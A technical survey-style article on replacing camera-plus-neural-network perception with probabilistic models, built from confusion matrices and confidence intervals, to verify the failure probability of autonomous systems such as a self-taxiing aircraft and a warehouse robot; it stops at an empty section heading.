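# Stochastic abstractions of neural network components in autonomous systems

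## Why a neural component is replaced by a probabilistic model

A stochastic abstraction is a small probabilistic model that replaces a neural network, and usually the camera feeding it, in a calculation of how likely the whole system is to fail. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that mathematically proves properties of programs and machines. Its practitioners can write down how an aircraft or car moves and how its controller reacts to a given reading, but they have no usable description of the camera and network that produce the reading. So they measure how often the readings are wrong and put those frequencies into the model instead.

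### The closed loop

The running example is an aircraft that steers itself along the centre line of a taxiway. Its camera photographs the pavement, a neural network estimates from the picture the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it, and a controller steers accordingly. The aircraft moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Boeing has developed an experimental system of this kind around a network named TaxiNet, which is the case study in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023).

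Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, write such a loop as four equations, where t counts time steps:

- x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)). The dynamics f take the true state x and the control command u to the next true state.
- y(t) = g(x(t), v(t)). The sensor g turns the true state into an observation y, here an image. The term v stands for everything else that affects the image.
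- z(t) = h(y(t)). The perception network h turns the image into an estimate z.
- u(t) = c(z(t)). The controller c turns the estimate into a command.

For the taxiing aircraft, f and c are short formulas. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) simulate a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between its front and back wheels. The true state is the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. Over a time step Δt, p becomes p + 5Δt·sin θ and θ becomes θ + Δt·tan φ, where φ is the steering angle. The controller sets φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂, where p̂ and θ̂ are the network's estimates of p and θ.

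Suppose the aircraft rolls parallel to the line, three metres to one side, and the network outputs zero for both numbers. Then φ is zero, so the aircraft stays three metres out. An estimate with the wrong sign would steer it further away. One such mistake may be harmless if the next picture yields a correct estimate, but several in a row can take the aircraft off the pavement. The network's accuracy alone does not distinguish these cases, so the analysis has to cover the loop.

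### Why the loop resists direct proof

A direct proof would substitute the four functions into one another and show that no permitted starting state leads off the taxiway. The network h is at least an explicit formula, but a very large one with very many inputs. When a controller reads the state directly, standard methods cut the input space into cells and bound the network's output on each. Katz and colleagues point out that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. According to Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, a grid of 128 by 128 cells was enough for the aircraft's two state variables. A greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 inputs, and halving the range of each gives 2^128 cells, a 39-digit number. Even that image was shrunk in the earlier work to keep verification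 tractable, from colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels, according to Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*.

The sensor g is a worse obstacle, because nobody has a formula for it. Such a formula would have to predict pixel values from the aircraft's position, the sunlight, the moisture on the pavement and the state of the paint. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) conclude that it makes no sense to prove anything mathematically about this function, since engineers may not know all the environmental variables, let alone how each one alters the image. A proof also needs a defined set of inputs to cover. The aircraft's state can be given as a range of metres and degrees, but a set of images would require a definition, in pixels, of everything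 that looks like a runway.

Then there is the fact that one true state yields many images. Two pictures taken at the same distance and heading differ with the light, the weather, the skid marks on the ground and whether a dash of the centre line happens to be in view. None of this is part of x; all of it sits in v. The network is deterministic, so the same image always produces the same estimate. But the same x with a different v produces a different image, and perhaps a different estimate. To someone who is told only x, the output of camera and network together is therefore a random quantity. Păsăreanu and colleagues accordingly treat the camera as a map from a state to a probability distribution over images, and the pair "camera plus network" as a map from a state to a probability distribution over estimates:

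α(x, z) = the probability that h(g(x, v)) = z, over the conditions v met in operation.

This α is the perception abstraction. It contains no pixels, and its size does not depend on how many parameters the network has. Estimating it requires test images labelled with their true states, but no model of the camera. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the mix of conditions stays fixed over time and the test images are independent draws from it. Fog and low sun last longer than one frame, so for a real aircraft the assumption is at best an approximation.

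### Chance and ignorance

Such a model uses probabilities for two reasons. Aleatory uncertainty is variability in the world itself, while epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates both with a car. The car will not reach exactly the same speed each time the same force is applied, and this uncertainty is aleatory because no realistic measurement removes the variation. If the car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, that uncertainty is epistemic because weighing the car on a better scale would resolve it.

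Both kinds of uncertainty are present in α. The network misreads some fraction of the pictures taken at a given position, which is aleatory uncertainty. Engineers know this fraction only roughly because they measured it on a limited set of test images, which adds epistemic uncertainty. *Optimal sequential decision making with probabilistic digital twins* (2021) notes that the boundary between the two depends on how the model is set up. A coin flip is aleatory, for example, but it also involves epistemic uncertainty if the coin's bias is unknown. For the aircraft, if an analyst adds fog to the state x, the model tracks part of what it had treated as chance.

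### Markov chains, decision processes and model checking

Once the states and estimates are finite in number, the loop becomes a Markov chain: a set of states with a fixed probability for each transition, where the next state depends only on the present one. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, build the chain by adding up, for each pair of states, the probabilities of all estimates that lead from one to the other. In the notation used here,

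P(x, x′) = Σ_z α(x, z) · [f(x, c(z)) = x′],

where the bracket equals 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

A three-state example with invented probabilities shows how this works. The aircraft is centred, drifting, or in error, meaning off the taxiway. When it is centred, the network's output is correct with probability 0.9; otherwise the controller makes a needless correction and the aircraft starts drifting. When it is drifting, the network detects this with probability 0.8 and the controller steers it back to the centre; otherwise it continues straight and leaves the taxiway. The error state is absorbing, meaning the aircraft cannot leave it.

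| From | to centred | to drifting | to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| centred | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| drifting | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| error | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The usual question about such a chain is P=?[F error], in which F means "eventually" and P=? asks for a probability. It belongs to probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a language for attaching probabilities to statements about how a system evolves. Here the answer is 1, since an aircraft that taxis for ever under these odds must leave the taxiway at some point; starting from the centre it takes 55 steps on average. The informative question has a time limit. Write e_k for the probability of reaching the error state within k steps. Then

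e_k(centred) = 0.9·e_{k−1}(centred) + 0.1·e_{k−1}(drifting)

e_k(drifting) = 0.8·e_{k−1}(centred) + 0.2

with both values zero at k = 0. For an aircraft that starts centred, the probability is 0.02 after two steps, 0.038 after three and about 0.156 after ten.

Epistemic uncertainty can change this result considerably. If the 0.2 rate of missed drifts came from ten misreadings in fifty test images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.3, which would put the ten-step error probability anywhere between 0.08 and 0.23. Interval models account for this uncertainty by carrying such ranges through the whole calculation.

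A Markov chain needs a probability for every transition, and sometimes that probability is unknown. For example, the state "drifting" might cover every position from two to eight metres off the line. A missed drift takes an aircraft at the outer edge off the taxiway but leaves one further in still drifting, and the probability of each position within the range is unknown. A Markov decision process (MDP) can represent this by allowing several actions in a state, each with its own transition probabilities. A strategy (also called a scheduler or policy) chooses among the actions, and once it is fixed, the MDP behaves as a Markov chain. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define verification as a check over all strategies, so the result is a minimum and a maximum probability. In the example, the ten-step error probability ranges from 0, if every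 missed drift happens well inside the range, to 0.156, if every one happens at the outer edge.

Requirements can also be written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs of a system. The formula G ¬error means that the system is never in error, and G(drifting → F centred) means that every drift is eventually followed by a return to the centre. A formula is a safety property if every run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps. G ¬error is a safety property, but the formula about returning is not, because the return might always come later. The lowest probability of G ¬error over all strategies is one minus the highest probability of F error, so over ten steps the example has a guaranteed safety probability of 0.844.

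Probabilistic model checking automates these calculations. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace it to work in the 1980s on randomised algorithms, and name PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as the mature general-purpose tools. Most such tools use value iteration, the step-by-step recursion shown above. The computation required grows polynomially with the size of the model, which has made it practical to analyse very large models, such as chains of more than 10^10 states for the Bluetooth protocol. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker list machine-learned components among the open challenges.

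### Tractable, conservative, precise

An abstraction is useful only if it is tractable. A table with one row per state and one column per estimate adds little complexity to a model that a checker can already handle.

It should also be conservative. Cleaveland and colleagues give the general definition. Let ψ be a safety property, M_sys the real system and M_abs the abstract model. The model is conservative if

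P_min(M_abs, ψ) ≤ P(M_sys, ψ),

that is, if the lowest safety probability the model allows is no higher than the real one. The model may understate safety and may never overstate it. For the dynamics and the controller, engineers know how to secure this: they add enough open choices to the MDP to cover every state the real machine could reach next. Perception has no formula from which to derive such a cover, only test data, and Cleaveland and colleagues describe provably conservative models of it as an open question in the earlier literature. The three-state example shows what can go wrong. The bound of 0.844 allows for every position within the drifting range, but it takes the measured error rates as exact. If the network really misses 30% of drifts, the true safety probability could be as low as 0.77, and the "guarantee" would be false.

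An abstraction can be conservative but useless. For example, a model in which the network may output anything at any time has a guaranteed safety probability of zero, or close to it. The abstraction should therefore also be precise, meaning close to the behaviour of the component it replaces. Precision conflicts with the other two requirements, because finer states follow the network more closely but make the model larger and leave fewer test images for each state.

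Authors differ in how they use these words. Hsieh and colleagues ask for abstractions that are safe, precise and intelligible to human designers. By "safe" they mean that the control loop avoids unsafe states when the abstraction replaces the network. An abstraction can be safe in this sense without being conservative, because the real network may still produce estimates outside it. They measure how often the network's estimates fall inside the abstraction, but do not claim to prove that they always do.

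### Simulation and worst-case verification

Simulation keeps the real network in the loop and counts failures. It needs no table of error rates and no assumption that successive images are independent, although its images are only as good as the program that renders them. Statistical model checking adds guarantees on the accuracy of the count. Rare failures are difficult to rule out because they require so many runs. To show with 95% confidence that an aircraft leaves the taxiway in fewer than one run in a million, an analyst needs about three million runs without a failure. Watson and colleagues add that the method does not suit models that leave some choices open, since a simulator has to pick one option. Falsification tools, which search for failing runs, find counterexamples efficiently, but finding none does not show that none exist.

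Worst-case verification of the network aims at certainty. Its most common form proves that small disturbances of a given image cannot change the output much. As Katz and colleagues observe, this covers pixel noise but not lighting or skid marks. They instead trained a second network to generate plausible runway images from a state, joined it to the controller network, and verified the pair. Akinwande and colleagues have taken this approach furthest, on an emergency-braking task with images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their procedure gave a definite result for all 10,000 cells of starting states with greyscale images, which took 1,043 GPU-hours, and for just over 80% of the cells with colour images, which took 550 GPU-hours.

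A cell that passes is safe for every image the generator can produce, which is a stronger claim than any probability below one. A cell fails if the method finds a single unsafe run, however unlikely the lighting that caused it. For the 3,464 greyscale cells that failed, the method does not show whether the car would crash once in ten approaches or once in ten million. The proofs also apply only to the image generator, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to the camera it replaces.

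## Models built from confusion matrices

Worst-case verification establishes whether a failure is possible. To work out how often it happens, an analyst needs error frequencies, and developers usually already have some in a confusion matrix. The matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each class the network can report, and each cell holds the number of test images with that combination. Dividing each cell by its row total gives an estimate of the perception abstraction α.

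### From counts to a Markov chain

Păsăreanu and colleagues build the abstraction and the chain as follows:

1. Cut the true state into a finite number of classes. If the network outputs numbers, such as metres, convert each output into the class it falls in.
2. For every class x, collect test images that were taken in that class.
3. Run the network on these images and count the answers. Let n(x, z) be the number of images from class x for which the estimate falls in class z.
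4. Divide each count by the total of its row: α(x, z) = n(x, z) / Σ_z′ n(x, z′).
5. Combine α with the controller c and the dynamics f. For each true class x and each estimate z, look up the command c(z), find the next state f(x, c(z)), and add α(x, z) to the probability of that transition.

Step 5 computes the sum for P(x, x′) given in the previous section. An analyst can carry out the whole procedure without access to the network's weights.

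Step 4 relies on the previous section's assumptions that the test images are independent and that the mix of conditions within each class is fixed. The balance between classes does not matter, because each row has its own total, so a test set with too many centred aircraft still yields correct error rates for drifting ones. But if one test image in ten was taken at dusk and the aircraft does half its taxiing at dusk, each row combines the error rates for dusk and for other times in the wrong proportion. This is one reason to fit separate models to bright and dark images. Step 5 also assumes that the network's errors are independent over time, because the chain draws a fresh estimate at every step.

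### The TaxiNet matrices

The TaxiNet study applies this procedure to 11,108 images supplied by the team's industrial partner. The network has 24 layers and outputs a distance in metres and an angle in degrees, with average errors of 1.19 metres and 7.9 degrees. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the 16-metre width of the taxiway into five bands of 3.2 metres (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and the heading into three classes about 23 degrees wide. An aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway by going more than 8 metres from the centre line, or if it turns more than 35 degrees away from the line, which makes it hard to manoeuvre.

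The counts for heading, and the probabilities they give, are as follows.

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Row of α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 0.675, 0.304, 0.021 |
| left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 0.043, 0.957, 0 |
| right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 0.377, 0.107, 0.516 |

The first row has 7,035 images, and 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. The network gets the heading class right in 70% of all images, but it recognises 96% of left headings and only 52% of right headings. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that this difference may be due to the position of the camera. The zero in the second row becomes a probability of zero, so that mistake cannot occur in the chain. A true error rate of one in a thousand could also produce no mistakes in 2,101 images, which is a reason to put confidence intervals on the entries.

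The network classifies position correctly in 62% of the images. It does best in the centre band, at 84%, which Păsăreanu and colleagues attribute to training runs in which the aircraft mostly followed the line. In the far-left band it is correct for only 25% of the images and outputs "centre" for 38%. It mistakes one side of the line for the other in 8 of the 5,997 images from the left and right bands, so Păsăreanu and colleagues are nearly right that it does not make this mistake.

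### One path off the taxiway

The controller can tell the aircraft to go straight on, turn left or turn right. If the estimate places the aircraft in the centre, the controller steers against the reported heading. If the estimate places it to one side, the controller steers back towards the line, unless the aircraft already seems to point that way, in which case the controller tells it to go straight on. A turn from a straight heading moves the aircraft one band over and leaves it pointing to that side. A turn in the opposite direction then straightens it, while going straight on carries it into the next band.

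An aircraft that starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead, can leave the taxiway in three steps:

- **Step 1.** The network reports the position correctly (probability 0.842) but reports a left heading (0.304). The controller steers right, and the aircraft ends up in the right band, pointing right. The probability is 0.842 × 0.304 = 0.256.
- **Step 2.** The network reports "centre" (0.339) and "straight" (0.377). The controller sees nothing to correct, and the aircraft rolls on into the far-right band. The probability is 0.128.
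- **Step 3.** The network again reports "centre" (0.240) and "straight" (0.377), and the aircraft rolls off the taxiway. The probability is 0.090.

The product is 0.003. Other misreadings lead to the same three commands, and including them raises the probability to 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.0091. The mirror-image path off the left side has a probability of 0.00006, about 160 times smaller, because the network rarely misses a left heading. A developer could not tell from the overall accuracy that nearly all early departures happen on one side.

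These products assume that errors in position and heading are independent, and Păsăreanu and colleagues use a separate matrix for each. But both estimates come from the same network looking at the same image, so a shadow that spoils one may well spoil the other. In step 2, the matrices give a probability of 0.339 for "centre" and 0.377 for "straight". The probability of getting both could be anywhere from 0 to 0.339, depending on how the errors coincide. Assuming independence gives 0.128. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that a single matrix over pairs of position and heading would be more precise. That 15-by-15 matrix would have 225 entries instead of 34, and some rows would rest on few images, since the whole far-left band has only 398.

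### The computed failure probabilities

The model checker PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such paths, which took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop in the largest reported case. Păsăreanu and colleagues publish the results as curves. The values below come from multiplying out their published transition probabilities for an aircraft that starts in the centre pointing straight ahead. In the second and fourth rows, a guard filters the network's estimates.

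| | Within 4 steps | Within 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway, no guard | 0.022 | 0.22 |
| Leaves the taxiway, with guard | 0.011 | 0.14 |
| Turns too far, no guard | 0.029 | 0.26 |
| Turns too far, with guard | 0.013 | 0.14 |

The relevant horizons are short because a separate planning layer divides the route into waypoints, and the system only steers between neighbouring ones. Even so, a 22% chance of leaving the taxiway should not be taken as a forecast for Boeing's aircraft, because a single steering command in the model moves the aircraft across a whole 3.2-metre band and into another heading class. One wrong command therefore has a much larger effect than a small steering correction would. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the result as an average-case analysis. They report that their industrial partner cared more about trends than exact probabilities, since the system was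 at an early stage, and was retraining the network based on the confusion matrices.

### Run-time guards

A run-time guard checks each estimate while the system is operating and rejects those likely to be wrong. Ready-made checks did not suit TaxiNet, partly because it outputs numbers rather than classes and partly because the team did not have its training data. The team instead used a tool called Prophecy to extract rules from the network. Prophecy ran the network on a separate set of 5,554 images, recorded the values of the neurons in its last hidden layers, and fitted decision trees that use these values to predict when the estimate will be off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One of the resulting rules has eight conditions on neuron values. All eight held for 755 of the images, and the network's error exceeded the permitted margin on every one of them.

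On the main data set, 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82.1%) passed the guard. Păsăreanu and colleagues recomputed both matrices from these images, since the controller would act only on them. Accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading. The most useful change was in the row for right headings, where the probability of a correct answer rose from 0.516 to 0.632 and the probability of a "left" report fell from 0.107 to 0.048. But for an aircraft in the right band, the probability of a correct position fell slightly, from 0.658 to 0.628.

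These modest gains halve the probability of leaving the taxiway within four steps, and cut the probability of turning too far by more than half. The effect is large because a failure takes several misreadings in a row, so small reductions in the chance of each one multiply. Over thirty steps the benefit is smaller but still considerable.

When an image fails the check, the system takes another picture. After ten failures in a row, it aborts and hands control to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot. With a failure rate of 0.179 per picture, the chance of an abort is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million, at each step, and about one in a million over thirty steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this as a sign that the fail-safe mechanism works well. However, the calculation treats the ten pictures as independent, and they all show the same stretch of taxiway in the same light. If all ten always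 passed or failed together, the system would abort at 18% of steps. The model also keeps the aircraft in place during retries. It uses the same pass rate in every state, although 95% of images with a left heading pass, compared with only 79% of those with a straight heading.

### Temporal-logic requirements

Two years before the TaxiNet study, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) turned a confusion matrix into a Markov chain in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They consider a car approaching a sidewalk that holds a pedestrian, some other object, or nothing. The car knows its own position and speed exactly. At every step the network labels what is on the sidewalk, and the controller treats that label as correct.

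The sidewalk's contents do not change during a run, so Badithela and colleagues build one chain for each of the three cases. For each state of the car and each label the network might give, their algorithm looks up the state the controller would move the car to and adds the label's probability to that transition. This is step 5 of the procedure above, with the true class held fixed. An analyst who knows how often each case occurs can weight the three results by those frequencies and average them to get an overall probability.

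The requirements are formulas in linear temporal logic. The road has 65 cells, and the sidewalk is beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian and must not stop there otherwise. It must never stop in an earlier cell. Badithela and colleagues prove that the chain satisfies such a formula with the same probability as the combined car and classifier. The proof is short because classification errors are the only source of chance in their model, so every run of the system corresponds to a path of equal probability in the chain. The proof guarantees that the translation is correct, but not that the matrix describes a real classifier, and the matrices in their example are made up for illustration.

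A per-image error rate can be a misleading guide to how often the car stops in time, as a calculation from the example shows. The network labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, as an object with probability 2/15, and as an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. The car can change its speed by at most one cell per step. If it starts in the first cell at a speed of 10, it has to brake at every step, because stopping takes 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 cells. The controller also slows down for objects, so either "pedestrian" or "object" is good enough for the first nine steps, but the last label has to be "pedestrian". The probability of stopping in time is therefore (12/15)^9 × 10/15 ≈ 0.09, or about one in eleven, even though the classifier recognises two pedestrians out of three. (The published text gives 0.895, evidently a misplaced decimal point.) A slower car has a better chance, because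 it can make up for a wrong label at a later step.

Badithela and colleagues also vary the precision and recall of the classifier. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the network reports, and precision is the share of its pedestrian reports that are correct. Developers of safety-critical systems usually accept lower precision in exchange for higher recall. In the model, higher recall makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, as intended, but also more likely to stop when nobody is there, which violates another requirement. Developers therefore cannot maximise either measure alone if the car has to meet all its requirements. They can use the chain to compare how different classifier settings affect satisfaction of the formulas, and choose a setting on that basis.

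### Choosing the controller as well

Both of these analyses take the controller as given. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepDECS, a method that uses confusion matrices to design the controller. As with the TaxiNet run-time guard, the system checks each of the network's answers as it arrives. The TaxiNet guard discards answers that fail the check, but DeepDECS passes both the answer and the result of the check to the controller, which can then react more cautiously to a doubtful answer.

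Calinescu and colleagues use two checks. The first requires the network's confidence, corrected to better match its observed accuracy, to be at least 0.8. The second requires the answer to be locally robust, meaning that no change to the input smaller than 0.05 would alter it. Since n checks have 2^n possible combinations of results, DeepDECS sorts the test data into 2^n groups and computes a confusion matrix for each.

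The main example is a mobile robot that travels between waypoints, for instance in a warehouse, and may meet another moving machine. The network takes five numbers giving the other machine's relative position and its motion, and predicts whether the two are on a collision course. The confidence check splits the 49,000 test samples as follows.

| Confidence check | True situation | Reported "collision course" | Reported "clear" |
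|---|---|---|---|
| passed | collision course | 2,302 | 180 |
| passed | clear | 1,266 | 25,095 |
| failed | collision course | 2,786 | 353 |
| failed | clear | 8,447 | 8,571 |

When the check passes, the network correctly classifies 93% of the collision courses and 95% of the clear ones. When the check fails, it still correctly classifies 89% of the collision courses, but only 50% of the clear ones. As a result, 65% of the alarms in this data set that passed the check were real, compared with 25% of those that failed it. A controller that knows the result of the check can wait after every alarm that passes and ignore some of those that fail.

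To put this into a Markov chain, DeepDECS needs the joint probability of an answer and a check result, given the true situation. For true class k, answer k̂ and check result v, this is

p(k, k̂, v) = C_v(k, k̂) / N_k,

where C_v is the matrix for the group with result v, and N_k is the number of samples of class k in all the groups together. There are 5,621 true collision courses, so the probability that the network reports one correctly and the check passes is 2,302 / 5,621 = 0.41. (The worked example in the article divides by the total within each group instead, which gives the accuracies quoted above and not the probabilities that the formula defines.)

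The engineer supplies a chain that describes how the system would behave with perfect perception. In the robot's chain, another machine is nearby with probability 0.8 and on a collision course with probability 0.25, waiting takes 5 units of time, and an uninterrupted trip to the next waypoint takes 9.95. DeepDECS extends each state with the network's output and the results of the checks. The states still include the true situation, which determines whether a collision occurs, but the controller's choices may depend only on the output and the check results.

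The model leaves those choices open as parameters. With one check, there are four parameters, each giving the probability that the robot waits after a particular combination of answer and check result. Calinescu and colleagues try every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which makes 14,641 controllers, and use PRISM to compute the collision probability and expected travel time of each. They discard every controller whose probability of a collision-free journey is below 0.9. From the rest they keep the Pareto-optimal ones, meaning those that no other controller beats on collision probability or travel time without doing worse on the other.

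Calinescu and colleagues also prove that whatever a controller achieves with the network, some controller with perfect perception could achieve too. The converse fails if two different true situations can produce the same answer and the same check results, because the controller cannot tell them apart. Another theorem states that adding a check never makes the best available controller worse, since a controller can always ignore the additional result. Even a check that is consistently wrong is useful, because the matrices show that its verdict should be reversed. However, the theorem assumes that the probabilities are exact. In practice, each additional check can double the number of groups among which the same test data must be divided, so each matrix is based on fewer samples. Calinescu and colleagues note that the number of groups stays small with only a few checks, such as three or fewer.

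*Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, gives the numerical results but required a collision-free probability of only 0.75. It measures how far on average the trade-offs available with the network are from those available with perfect perception. For the robot, this distance was 0.20 without checks, 0.14 with the confidence check, 0.13 with the robustness check and 0.11 with both.

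The other case study concerns cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Sensors record the car's motion and the driver's eye movements and heart rate, and a network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. The controller decides when to issue visual, acoustic or haptic alerts. It must keep the accumulated risk and the nuisance to the driver over a 45-minute trip within limits and as low as possible. The data came from a study of drivers in a simulator. There were too many possible controllers to test, so Calinescu and colleagues used a search program that finds close approximations to the best ones. The distance from perfect perception fell from 300 without checks to 78 with the robustness check, 48 with the confidence check and 41 with both. These distances can't be compared with the robot's because the units differ, but in both case studies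 most of the improvement came from adding the first check.

As a baseline, Calinescu and colleagues ignored the confusion matrix and designed robot controllers on the assumption that the network is always right. The collision probabilities and travel times predicted by this model typically differed from the controllers' actual ones.

Calinescu and colleagues also tested the robot controllers in simulation, running each one on 100 journeys at each of three lengths (100, 1,000 and 10,000 waypoints). The differences between the predicted and observed collision rates and travel times shrank rapidly as the journeys became longer. This is good evidence that the chain correctly combines the error rates with the robot's behaviour. However, the samples used to build the matrices came from the same simulator, so the test is weak evidence that the error rates would hold in a real warehouse.

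## Probability intervals for limited data and coarse states

The TaxiNet chain leaves out one mistake, a right heading reported for an aircraft that points left, because it never occurred in 2,101 test images. The mistake would be dangerous because, if the network also reports "centre", the controller turns the aircraft further left, past the 35-degree limit, in a single step.

Interval models replace such point estimates with ranges. A wide enough range can also account for any variation in the network's error rate across the band of positions that one matrix entry covers.

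### What 2,101 images can rule out

The usual range for an error rate is the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. Suppose a network makes k mistakes on n independent images. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the error rate at which k or fewer mistakes would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more mistakes would have a probability of 2.5%. If k is zero, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit p solves

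(1 − p)^n = 0.025.

For n = 2,101 this gives p = 1 − 0.025^(1/2101) ≈ 0.00175. The data are therefore compatible with a network that mistakes a left heading for a right heading in about one image in 570. The network reported 91 left headings as straight, which gives an estimate of 0.043 and an interval from about 0.035 to 0.053.

A 95% confidence level means that if a team collected many test sets and computed an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Some simpler formulas fall short of their stated level, especially when errors are rare. Cleaveland and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson interval because it never falls short.

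The effect of the missing mistake depends on where the aircraft is. According to the published transition probabilities, an aircraft that is in the left band and pointing left will turn too far at the next step with probability of about 0.00004. If the true rate of the missing mistake is 0.00175, that probability rises to about 0.0011, more than twenty times higher. Over the first two steps from the centre line, however, the mistake adds only about 0.00013 to a failure probability of 0.0098, because the aircraft is seldom in that position so early and the network makes other heading errors far more often.

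A more accurate network would have more zeros in its matrix, and the upper limits on those zeros would make up most of the computed risk. With no mistakes in n images, the upper limit is about 3.7/n, so very rare errors are about as hard to rule out with images as rare failures are in simulation.

### The FACT analysis of TaxiNet

Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a model checker that gives a range for the probability of a whole property, to compute confidence intervals for TaxiNet. The user replaces each estimated probability in the chain with a parameter and supplies the counts from the confusion matrix. FACT derives an algebraic formula for the failure probability in terms of these parameters. It then uses the counts to compute intervals that hold for all the parameters together, and searches within them for the formula's smallest and largest values.

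The results, published as graphs, cover confidence levels from 95% to 99%. The intervals are narrower for the system with the run-time guard than for the system without it. Both sets of intervals apply only to very short runs, because FACT could not finish within two hours for horizon settings above 4. In the published code, a setting of 4 allows three moves.

These intervals still leave out mistakes that never occurred in the data. Strictly, each zero in the matrix should have its own parameter with a count of zero, and Păsăreanu and colleagues tried this. For the turning limit on the unguarded system, with a horizon of 3, it increased the computing time from 6 seconds to 141. FACT gave no results for the other properties or for the guarded system. Since the two intervals they could compare hardly differed, they dropped the unobserved mistakes from the analysis. The small effect calculated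 above supports that choice for a run of two moves, but not necessarily for one of thirty, when the aircraft has had more time to drift away from the centre.

FACT's intervals for the probability that the guard aborts did not widen steadily as the confidence level rose, as they should have. Păsăreanu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation software could not handle such small numbers.

### Interval Markov decision processes

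An interval Markov decision process avoids the algebraic formula by keeping the intervals in the model. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) defines the model as a finite set of states and actions, with a lower and an upper bound on the probability of every transition. For each state and action, the lower bounds must add up to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1, so that at least one probability distribution fits between them. The definition treats the uncertainty as an opponent called "nature". At each step, a policy chooses an action, and nature then chooses any distribution within the bounds.

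Nature cannot set every probability to its limit at once, because the probabilities must sum to 1. Take an aircraft that is in the right band and points right, and suppose the network places it in the centre. The 95% intervals for the reported heading are about 0.09 to 0.12 for "left", 0.36 to 0.40 for "straight" and 0.49 to 0.54 for "right". The report "left" is the most harmful, because the controller then turns the aircraft further right. In the worst case, nature gives "left" its maximum of 0.12 and the correct report its minimum of 0.49, which leaves 0.39 for "straight", slightly less than its maximum.

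The same rule works for any number of successors. A program gives each successor its lower bound, then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the worst successor and filling each one up to its upper bound. Sorting the successors is much quicker than checking every corner of the set of permitted distributions, which can have a great many. With eleven successors that each have the interval from 1/12 to 3/12, a formula given by Bahmani and colleagues yields 2,772 corners.

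The calculation then follows the recursion for an ordinary Markov chain, with nature's choice added at every step. Let e_k(x) be the highest probability of reaching an error from state x within k steps. For every state other than the error state,

e_k(x) = max over permitted p of Σ_x′ p(x′) · e_{k−1}(x′),

and e_k(error) = 1. One minus the result is the lower bound on safety. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the upper bound. If the model also contains open choices, such as several possible next positions, the maximum or minimum runs over those as well.

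Suppose that, in the three-state example from the opening section, the network misread 10 of 100 images of a centred aircraft and missed 10 of 50 drifts. The Clopper-Pearson intervals are 0.049 to 0.176 for the first error rate and 0.100 to 0.337 for the second. The probability of leaving the taxiway within ten steps was 0.156 with the point estimates. With the intervals, it lies between 0.04 and 0.39, so the guaranteed safety probability is only 0.61.

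In an interval MDP, the transition distribution may differ each time the aircraft returns to the same state, whereas FACT assigns each unknown rate one value for the whole run. An interval MDP can therefore give wider bounds than FACT would from the same intervals, but it needs only the step-by-step calculation.

Intervals that start at zero need special care. Suppose the network never missed a drift in the test, so the interval for its miss rate runs from zero to some small number. If the aircraft taxis forever, the probability that it eventually leaves the taxiway is 1 for any miss rate above zero, but 0 if the rate is exactly zero.

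Cleaveland and colleagues rule this case out by requiring a positive lower bound for every possible transition, because the model-checking algorithms they use rely on a fixed set of possible transitions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), which also puts confidence intervals into an interval MDP, allows lower bounds of zero. Bahmani and colleagues call models with such intervals unstable. They show that checking general temporal-logic requirements on these models requires methods for solving games, whereas faster methods for ordinary MDPs are enough if nature cannot remove a transition. For questions with a time limit, the recursion above works in both cases.

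### Error rates that vary within a bin

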